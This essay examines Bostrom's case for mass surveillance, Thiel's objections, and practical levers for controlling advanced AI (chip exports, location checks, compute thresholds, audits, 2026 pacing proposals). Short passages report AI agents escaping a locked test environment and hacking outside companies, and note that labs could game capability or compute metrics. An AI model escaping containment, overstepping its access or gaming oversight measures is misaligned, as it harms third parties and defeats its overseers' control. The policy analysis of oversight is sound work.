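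A state might try to produce fewer such people through the kind of upbringing that Lewis feared. Bostrom expects little from this, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Halving the number of attackers covers only about 0.3 of one of these tenfold steps, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. That removes about 10% of the risk over a range of three steps, and about 5% over six. These figures match the reductions that Bostrom calls plausible.

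If one release of a germ could kill billions, every country would have to enforce the ban. Bostrom compares a state that refused, even to protect its citizens' constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance, but he does not insist on a world state. Under his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough, though he does not suggest that this would be legitimate.

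### The freedom tag

A government can police people with informers and raids, as it does in the easy-nukes story. The fourth step, that it needs advanced equipment, depends on how few failures it can tolerate. Bostrom's example of a system with near-perfect reliability is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can question the wearer through the tag or send the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them. Secret codes would not hide their messages, because the cameras would show whatever they typed or read.

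Bostrom chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He did not forecast when the price would fall that far, but he thought cheaper cameras and computing might soon make the system affordable. It might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

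### How few failures the state could allow

An invented example shows how reliable the state would have to be. Suppose one million people could build a weapon that destroys a city, and one in 100,000 of them tries each year. That gives 10 attempts a year, or 1,000 a century. To hold successes to an average of one a century, the state would have to stop 99.9% of attempts, and the chance of at least one success in any given century would still be about 63%. To bring that chance below 10%, the state would have to stop about 99.99%.

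Now suppose the technology becomes ten times more accessible, while the share of people who try and the rate of false alarms stay the same.

| | One million people could build it | Ten million people could build it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 100 |
| Share the state must stop to average one success a century | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Innocent people flagged a year, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |

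In the first column, the system flags about 1,000 innocent people and at most 10 plotters, so a flagged person has roughly a 1% chance of being guilty. A government that jailed everyone flagged would jail 100 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom uses the same ratio. He thinks the public would probably strongly support locking up "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter" after a few great cities had been ruined.

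The figure of 1,000 is also rather optimistic. It treats 0.1% as the error rate for a whole year, but a program with that error rate each day would flag 1,000 people a day. It also depends on the state knowing who the million are. If the state had to monitor a country of 100 million to find them, it would flag about 100,000 innocent people a year for the same 10 plotters. Officers could clear most of them with a second check, but each extra check could also clear a plotter by mistake, and the 99.9% requirement applies to the whole process.

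The calculation also assumes that plotters fail independently of each other, but real plotters would not. If one found a place the cameras did not cover and told the others, a system that had worked for decades could miss several attempts in a month.

### What the state must keep to itself

The fifth step goes further than the others justify. Monitoring everyone requires powerful tools, but the public could share in their use. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines a system that sends anonymised suspicious video to 100 random citizens and passes it to the authorities only if at least ten of them want an investigation. He also suggests systems that can operate only with the permission of several independent bodies.

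The state does have to deny people the forbidden weapon and any reliable way of escaping the monitoring, but it might keep the weapon for itself. Bostrom mentions that a global institution enforcing nuclear disarmament could retain its own nuclear arsenal in case somebody broke the ban. That arrangement fits the fifth step exactly, and it would leave the rest of the world relying on the institution's good behaviour.

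Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views. He also acknowledges that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. But waiting for a clear threat might also be disastrous, because a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction and leave only hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use those powers.

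American experience suggests that such a system would be hard to get rid of. In 2003, Congress withdrew funding from Total Information Awareness, a Defense Department plan for a central database to track terrorists. But according to Reason's *Donald Trump and Peter Thiel Are Using AI To Supercharge the Surveillance State* (2025), the work continued under the code name "basketball", and the National Security Agency absorbed it.

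Bostrom gives no overall verdict. He thinks the possibility of a black ball is a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but that other considerations might outweigh it.

### Thiel's Luddite

Peter Thiel accepts much of this reasoning and treats it as a reason to reject the ban. In his 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he took Bostrom's argument to imply that someone would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop dangerous AI. He said that anything able to do that would be powerful enough to control the whole world.

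He developed the point in four private lectures that began in San Francisco in September 2025. He said that in the 17th or 18th century the Antichrist would have been a scientist doing evil and crazy science. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the 21st-century Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". A Luddite is an opponent of new technology, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s.

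In two old novels, the Antichrist takes over the world largely by giving hypnotic speeches. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that this was a plot hole, and he thinks the atomic bomb provides the missing explanation. Since 1945 people have had reason to fear the end of the world, so a leader could win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. The same promise would have won far less support in 1750, when nobody had such destructive weapons.

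Like Thiel, Bostrom expects frightened people to accept extreme surveillance, though Thiel's tone suggests less agreement between them. They differ over whether that acceptance could be justified. Bostrom asks what people should do if the danger is real, while Thiel grants that it may be but thinks the proposed protection is the greater threat.

He gives a poor reason for ranking them that way. He argues that people should worry much more about the Antichrist because hardly anyone does, while everyone already worries about Armageddon. Neglect is a good reason to give a danger more attention, but it does not make the danger more likely or worse.

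Thiel also misdescribes Bostrom. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that Thiel named Bostrom, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. But Bostrom wrote that halting all technological development is hardly realistic and would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. He proposed policing and global governance partly so that science could safely continue. In the Hoover interview, Thiel also said that Bostrom's solution would force people to have less diverse views. Bostrom's paper does consider changing what people want, but concludes that this offers only limited protection.

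Lichtenberg makes a different complaint, that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. He points out that nobody can argue in good faith about a particular AI rule with someone who thinks its supporters are soldiers of the Antichrist, though he does not accuse Thiel of insincerity. Thiel's investments are a reason to check his claims carefully, but they are not evidence of whether a world government would be a tyranny.

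### Douthat's objection

The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat challenged Thiel more directly in a podcast interview in June 2025, suggesting that the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was building, meaning the software Palantir sells to governments. Douthat said such a ruler could end technological progress and still like "what Palantir has done so far". Thiel might then hasten the arrival of the tyrant he was warning about.

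In Reason's account, Thiel replied that this was "obviously" not what he thought he was doing. Douthat agreed it was unlikely, but said he was interested in how the world would become willing to submit to permanent authoritarian rule.

Thiel's reply is about his intentions, which Douthat had not questioned. People can sell tools with honest intentions and still have them misused later. Thiel's lectures answer Douthat's follow-up better, because they explain how fear could make people submit, but they also strengthen the original objection. In the third lecture he listed tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as features of an "Antichrist-like system", and remarked that it had become difficult to hide one's money. Banks and treasuries run that system on computers, so the tyrant Thiel fears already depends on technology and can be a Luddite only about other people's machines.

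### Freezing technology or staying ahead

A ruler would find it simpler to keep the cameras and stop all further invention than to stay ahead of every inventor. In their First Things essay, Thiel and Wolfe discuss a fictional example, the World Government in the Japanese comic *One Piece*. It has ruled the oceans for 800 years, suppresses knowledge of an older technology and owns something like a nuclear bomb. Even this government needed an inventor, the scientist Vegapunk, to create its weapon. Vegapunk later tells the world about the lost technology, and the government orders his execution.

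Outside fiction, a state with rivals could not safely freeze its technology for long, for the reason Mansfield gave about gunpowder. Thiel applied the same reasoning to AI in July 2026. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* reports his claim that Pope Leo XIV's calls for regulation would slow American technology and give China an advantage. The claim assumes that China would not slow down too, and an agreement between the two countries would have to ensure that it did.

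A world state would have no rivals, so it could freeze technology if its police were already good enough. It would still face several problems:

- **More people could learn to make existing weapons.** Instructions spread and parts get cheaper without any new science. If ten times as many people could build the weapon in the invented example, a system that stopped 99.9% of attempts would start to allow about one success every ten years.
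- **More people might want to use them.** Thiel expects a society with no growth to become nastier, because one person can gain only at another's expense. If the share who tried rose from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the state would need the same improvement in detection.
- **The equipment would wear out.** The state would have to keep factories for cameras and computers, along with engineers who understood them well enough to repair them, and therefore perhaps well enough to improve or sabotage them.
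- **The danger would never pass.** In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability can close when somebody invents an affordable defence against it. A state that stopped all research would give up that chance and would need its surveillance for as long as people remembered how to make the weapon.

The other choice is to forbid private research and continue it in government laboratories. Police could then keep up with the people they were watching, but the state would create new dangers, as American scientists did with the Castle Bravo nuclear test. It would also have to trust its staff. In the easy-nukes story, careless and disgruntled laboratory employees leak the secret, and spies carry it abroad.

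Farrow says that the Antichrist in Thiel and Wolfe's essay either monopolises technology to stop progress or stops progress to gain a monopoly. To stay in power, a ruler who wants to stop progress needs enough technology to catch anyone who breaks the ban, and could stop improving it if the threat stayed the same, while a ruler who wants a monopoly only has to keep others from catching up.

Bostrom favours differential technological development, which means slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Science need not stop, but somebody has to judge which inventions are protective, often before they exist. The fellows of Salomon's House had an easier task, because they decided what to do with inventions that were already finished. Thiel would rather keep inventing and, according to The Catholic Herald (2026), regards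 technological advance as an existential necessity for civilisation.

### Restraint by treaty

Many limits on dangerous technology, most famously those on nuclear weapons, don't need anything like a freedom tag. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, not to acquire these weapons, and they let international inspectors check their nuclear material. Bostrom himself notes that, as of 2019, nobody had used an atomic bomb in war since 1945, only nine states had them, and no private group was known to have one. He credits this partly to treaties and other efforts to stop the weapons from spreading.

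The inspectors could manage without watching everyone because a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials are a chokepoint, a scarce input through which a state can control a whole technology. Almost anyone can read about nuclear physics, but a country usually needs large industrial plants to make the material, and inspectors can visit those plants or look for them. The third step of the argument, that a ban must reach everyone able to break it, is still true, but it is much less alarming when the people to be watched number in the thousands.

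The record has serious gaps. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty did little to disarm the states that already had nuclear weapons. The superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, though scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low. Nuclear treaties have been better at stopping more states from getting bombs than at disarming the states that have them. The treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, and its other members promise not to acquire the weapons. Some governments therefore hold technology that they deny to others, as in the fifth step, but without universal surveillance.

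Biology may be harder to control in this way, since living things reproduce and many laboratories own the equipment. Bostrom still suggests some targeted measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines, and staff who handle dangerous germs could undergo background checks. He warns that such measures cover only some of the dangers and may be temporary. A malicious researcher could move to a country with laxer rules, and existing checks focus on samples of germs, while information is increasingly the greater worry.

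If a black-ball technology were as easy to make as the bomb in Bostrom's story, inspectors would have no special factory to visit. Treaties are therefore an answer to the argument only when a technology has a chokepoint, and new inventions can remove that chokepoint. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers because a method that used less energy or a smaller plant would make a secret bomb programme easier. The most advanced AI also depends on a scarce input, the specialised chips that companies use to train and run it.

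## How a state could control access to advanced AI

A government could intervene at any stage in the production and use of an advanced AI system. Engineers design the chips, factories make them, exporters ship them, and companies install them in data centres, which are buildings full of networked computers. A developer then uses the chips to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Finally, the developer releases the model and people use it. Only a handful of companies work at the early stages, so a government that intervened there would have to watch far fewer people than one that tried to control everyone who uses the model.

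| Stage | What the authority can see | What it can stop | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Factories and orders for chipmaking machines | Sale and servicing of the machines | Several countries have export controls |
| Export | Licence applications and declared buyers | Shipments | US licensing in force; location checks in a bill and in optional software |
| Data centres | Buildings, power use, chip purchases | Construction, power, further chips | Ways to verify what the chips are doing are mostly at the research stage |
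| Training runs | Whatever the developer reports or auditors find | A run, if the law allows it | Some reporting duties in force; a US power to block runs only proposed |
| Release | Test results | Sale in its own market | EU powers in force; US federal testing voluntary |
| Use | Accounts and conversations, if companies hand them over | A request or an account | Companies mostly police this themselves |

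### Chips and the machines that make them

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia in California designs most of them. A government can therefore start with ASML's customer list to find out who could make such chips. The machines are about the size of a bus and depend on ASML's engineers and spare parts, so a government can block a sale and later block repairs. This requires customs officers and a licensing office, but hardly any control technology.

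But no government owns the whole supply chain. The United States has considerable influence because foreign machines contain American technology, yet it relies on the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to enforce matching rules. A centralised state in the strict sense would not need their consent. The current arrangement is closer to a cartel of governments, and any important member could weaken it.

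Controls at this stage also work slowly, because chips that companies have already bought keep running for years. A country that cannot buy the machines also has a strong reason to develop its own, and China has spent heavily on doing so.

### Export licences and chip location

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it that May, days before companies had to comply. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip. Previously, its default had been to refuse such sales.

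The policy remains contested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, wants the United States to keep its controls while seeking safety agreements with China. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed all year over China and open-source AI.

A licensing officer is told who is buying the chips and what for, but sees very little after delivery. If nobody can check compliance after the sale, the licence depends mostly on the buyer keeping their word. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips.

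Location checks are meant to fill this gap. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area further. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because networks also add delays. The method works only if the key has stayed inside the chip and the owner allows the chip to answer.

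The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had reached an unauthorised location. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that customers can choose to install to track the location of their own chips.

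A location check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. Some researchers have gone further and proposed chips that stop working unless the owner renews a licence. Nvidia has publicly opposed any built-in "kill switch". A government with a kill switch could enforce its rules immediately without sending anyone to the site, but it could also shut down a foreign hospital's computers during a trade dispute, and so could anyone who stole the codes. A kill switch would give a state much more control than a location check, which only helps it find people who break its rules. Every owner would depend on the state's continuing permission, which is the kind of power Lewis thought the makers of aeroplanes and radios had over their customers.

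### What a data centre is running

A large data centre is hard to hide. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, including cooling, would draw about 140 megawatts, more power than 100,000 American homes use. Satellite pictures, building permits and electricity records would all reveal it. But the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or predict the shapes of proteins, and the building looks the same from outside in each case.

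In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters, and the developer would keep a record of the data and steps that led from each snapshot to the next. Inspectors would pick a stretch of training at random and run it again. If the result did not match the next snapshot, the developer's record would be wrong. Both sides would have to trust the computers the inspectors used, because the snapshots are the developer's most valuable secrets. Governments do not yet use this method to police training.

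Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start with accounting instead. Each company would log all the computing power, or compute, it uses, recording the user, the model and the kind of work. An independent auditor would check the log, and the company would publish the totals. Regulators could then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, the company could keep all its chips and most of its business while this share falls from 66% to 20% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

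Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. Whether that is good enough depends on the cap. In a blog post on the same plan, they estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, by about a year. If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allowed.

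In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute and said it would give outside evaluators access like that of its internal risk teams. A regulator would learn far more from this than from an electricity bill, but for now the company decides what to offer.

Watching only the leading developers would also leave out most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta probably used less than half. To know about every large training run, a government would also have to watch cloud companies and other companies that own many chips.

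### Why a fixed compute threshold decays

Lawmakers tend to define dangerous models by the number of computing operations used in training because a developer can estimate that number before training starts, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California uses the same figure in SB 53, its law on safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks.

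But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations today takes C ÷ 6ᵗ after t years. The table applies this rate to a model that first took 10²⁶ operations. The last column assumes a 100-day training run on H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

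| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | about 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 130 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | about 22 |

The government is looking for a large industrial site in the first row, but in the last row only for three servers that would fit in a cupboard. Newer chips would reduce the numbers further.

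Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. At a sixfold gain each year, the computing needed falls tenfold in about 15 months, so a cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ gives a regulator about 15 months before the same problem returns. If the true rate were threefold, it would give about 25 months. Legislatures often take that long to pass a bill. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard because they act so slowly.

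The sixfold figure is an average, and it may not hold for every skill or continue for four years. But the 10²⁶ line already seems to miss important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less.

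In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

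Kaplan's figures alarmed some people who had hoped to verify international agreements by counting chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that trailing developers with unmonitored compute might be able to build something dangerous soon, or even already. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods tripled efficiency, an equally capable model would still take 10²⁶ operations.

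Both points can be right, because they concern different dangers. A fixed threshold eventually fails to keep people from getting a particular ability, such as designing a deadly germ, because more people can afford it every year. The threshold matters less if the danger is that one company or government will get far ahead of everyone else. The leaders can apply the same efficient methods to far more chips, so the most powerful models are still most likely to be at the biggest sites, where inspectors would be watching.

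Lawmakers can avoid some of the decay by updating the compute threshold or using other triggers. The European Commission can amend its threshold and can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. However, a capability test can show that a model is dangerous only after the developer already has it.

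### Release and use

The EU has the strongest powers over release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the Commission influence over any company that wants European customers, but it still can't stop an American company from training a model in Texas and selling it in Brazil.

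American federal oversight has grown quickly but remains voluntary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order on 2 June then called for a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Officials decided not to publish the finished framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know how the government vets models before release.

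Bacon's Salomon's House decided what to publish in much the same way, with a small group consulting in private. There may be good reasons to hide some tests, since developers could train models to pass them. But if the public cannot see the rules, it cannot tell whether the framework is strict or whether officials treat one company more leniently than another.

In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is also voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Binding American rules have come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident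 reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

Controlling the release of AI models does not restrict how developers use them before release. A developer can use a finished model inside the company for months, including to help build the next one, without customers or market regulators seeing it.

A company that sells access to a model running on its own computers can use automated classifiers to check each request for signs of a cyberattack or a weapons project. It can then refuse the request or close the account. It loses this control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run them on their own hardware.

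A government could use this stage without seeing anyone's conversations, by setting safety standards and penalising companies that fail to meet them. It could also require companies to check customers' identities and report suspicious questions, as banks report suspicious payments. The second policy would come close to the keystroke monitoring that Thiel fears, at least for messages to a chatbot. The tools already exist, because companies use much the same ones to enforce their own rules.

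### The 2026 proposals to slow development

Until 2026, few leading developers asked for powers to slow the whole industry. On 4 June that year, Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a mechanism that could pause development worldwide, Axios reports. On 28 July, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not demand an immediate one.

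OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said that AI progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it. The case for preparing early is strong if the tools take years to make. A government that waits until it is frightened will have to use whatever tools already exist, and if nobody has tested chip audits, they will be less attractive than emergency police powers.

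In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He opposes stopping or pausing development altogether because he thinks it is infeasible, would deny people great benefits and might let authoritarian states build the technology first. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that under his plan a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Parekh says Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the wait.

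The wait would matter more as AI got faster. If each model helps to build its successor, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four such steps a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26, even if the new models could finish the work in an afternoon. Researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime, so a wait is much milder than a pause of the same length. To enforce the wait, an inspector has to know which model is doing which job inside the company. Satellites can't provide that information, which is why Amodei's embedded evaluators are important to the plan.

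On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

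They suggest perplexity as a yardstick. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it a week earlier. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so better models score lower. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

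A limit on perplexity would not weaken over time as a compute limit does, because a better predictor would get a better score even if a more efficient algorithm had produced it with less compute. But Kaplan, who welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's scores in reply, points out that perplexity covers only the first phase of training. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems and writing working code, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do. A limit might also push companies to put more effort into the second phase, and Kaplan warns that they could game the score.

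Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, they are proposing an agreement but not yet a system of control. They also write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". An agreement among the leading companies could weaken that competition, especially if they chose the measure and judged one another's safeguards.

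### The charge of regulatory capture

White House adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Big companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones, so they may welcome rules that keep new competitors out. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had raised a related objection in September, when he said that a company that wants to slow down does not need the government's permission.

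He is right that it doesn't. OpenAI says it stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. It also says this came "at a real competitive cost", and that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. One company's voluntary pause makes its own models safer for a while but doesn't slow anyone else, so it does little if the danger comes from competition among all the companies.

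Anthropic responds to concerns about regulatory capture by saying that some of its proposals would burden it more than its rivals. Since June it has asked for the threshold for large developers' models to be lowered from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish argues that this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently. Rivals' best models may already be above the 10²⁶ threshold, while many of Anthropic's are below it. He admits that he cannot see the other companies' figures.

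This is a good answer to the suggestion that Anthropic wants to burden OpenAI or Google, but a weaker answer to concerns about start-ups, the usual victims of regulatory capture. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 2,900 H100 chips for 100 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $14 million, which a promising start-up can raise. Limiting the rules to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, protects most start-ups, provided that the definition of "large" isn't stretched to include them.

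A company can profit from a rule that the public also needs, as seat-belt makers did from seat-belt laws. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, therefore accepts the need for regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. This is evidence that the companies are worried, or want to appear so, but it does not show which limits legislators should choose. Published rules, independent inspectors and a way for small companies to challenge decisions would all make regulatory capture harder. The secret American vetting framework has, at best, independent inspectors.

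### From a few sites to everyone

Nearly all controls now in force or under discussion are narrow. They apply to chip exporters, owners of large data centres and developers of advanced models, who know they are subject to the rules and can challenge them in court. Data centre inspectors need to know what the computers are doing and have no reason to monitor the private conversations of people living nearby.

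General monitoring reverses this. The government does not know who might break the rules, so it collects information about everybody and looks for suspects in it, as in Bostrom's scheme of wearable cameras. Almost everyone it watches is innocent, and most do not know when an official is looking at their records. The information would also have other uses. A log of what citizens ask their chatbots, unlike a log of training runs, would help a ruler find dissidents.

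Cheaper training would be the strongest pressure to move from narrow controls to general ones. While training a dangerous model takes 29,000 chips, the government can visit the few hundred places that might have them. Once 22 are enough, it would have to keep track of universities, small firms and hobbyists. Regulators would probably extend monitoring to the public gradually, without a vote, by lowering the chip threshold as the technology improved.

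Controls on training come too late once somebody has published or stolen a model, so a government that feared such a model would also have to watch the people using it. After a serious attack, voters could demand wider government powers within days, particularly if companies already had the monitoring software and only needed an order to share the results. A government that distrusted its rivals might refuse to limit its own developers even as it searched for hidden projects at home and abroad.

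None of this makes the change inevitable. While training is still expensive, a government could prepare for when it is cheap, for example by fixing vulnerable software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. That would reduce the harm a cheap model could do, so the government would have less reason to look for everyone who had one. Legislators could also require a new vote before a threshold fell low enough to cover more than large companies, so that wider monitoring would at least be a public decision. If a cheap model could kill millions despite these precautions, the government would face the choice that Bostrom described.

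Narrow control has a danger even if it stays narrow, because an authority that can block any large training run can also exempt itself or favour a company that does what it wants. Having fewer sites makes them easier to inspect, but also easier to seize. Merging them into a single national AI project would make inspection easiest, but whoever ran the project would control the most powerful models.

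## How AI could free rulers from needing other people

Even a government with the most powerful AI models still needs many people to carry out its orders. Soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers can refuse to cooperate, so rulers who want to stay in power have to avoid provoking too many of them at once.

In March 1920 the German nationalist Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with paramilitary troops, and the elected government fled. Workers went on a general strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions and the central bank refused to give him money. He had enough armed men to take the ministries, but he gave up after four days because too few people were willing to run them.

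Soldiers can refuse as well. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A special forces commander later said he had not carried out an order to drag the legislators out. The legislators voted to end martial law within three hours of Yoon's declaration.

Soldiers' refusal to obey does not always help the lawful side. Germany's elected government had to flee in 1920 because the army's leaders would not fight Kapp's troops. A decent government might therefore want soldiers who always obey.

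Taxpayers limit rulers more slowly. A government funded by taxes on wages needs people to be healthy and skilled enough to earn them, and reasonably content. Governments funded by oil have less need of such a population, and many of them are autocracies. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so a government can become less dependent on its citizens' money without escaping their control.

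### Replacing the people a ruler needs

AI could weaken each of these limits, though probably not all at the same time. Armed drones and robots could do the work of soldiers. Software could search messages and camera footage for opponents, as Chinese police already do with facial recognition, so a ruler would need fewer informers. Strauss's universal tyrant still depended on people to search the houses, and some of them could have ignored what they found.

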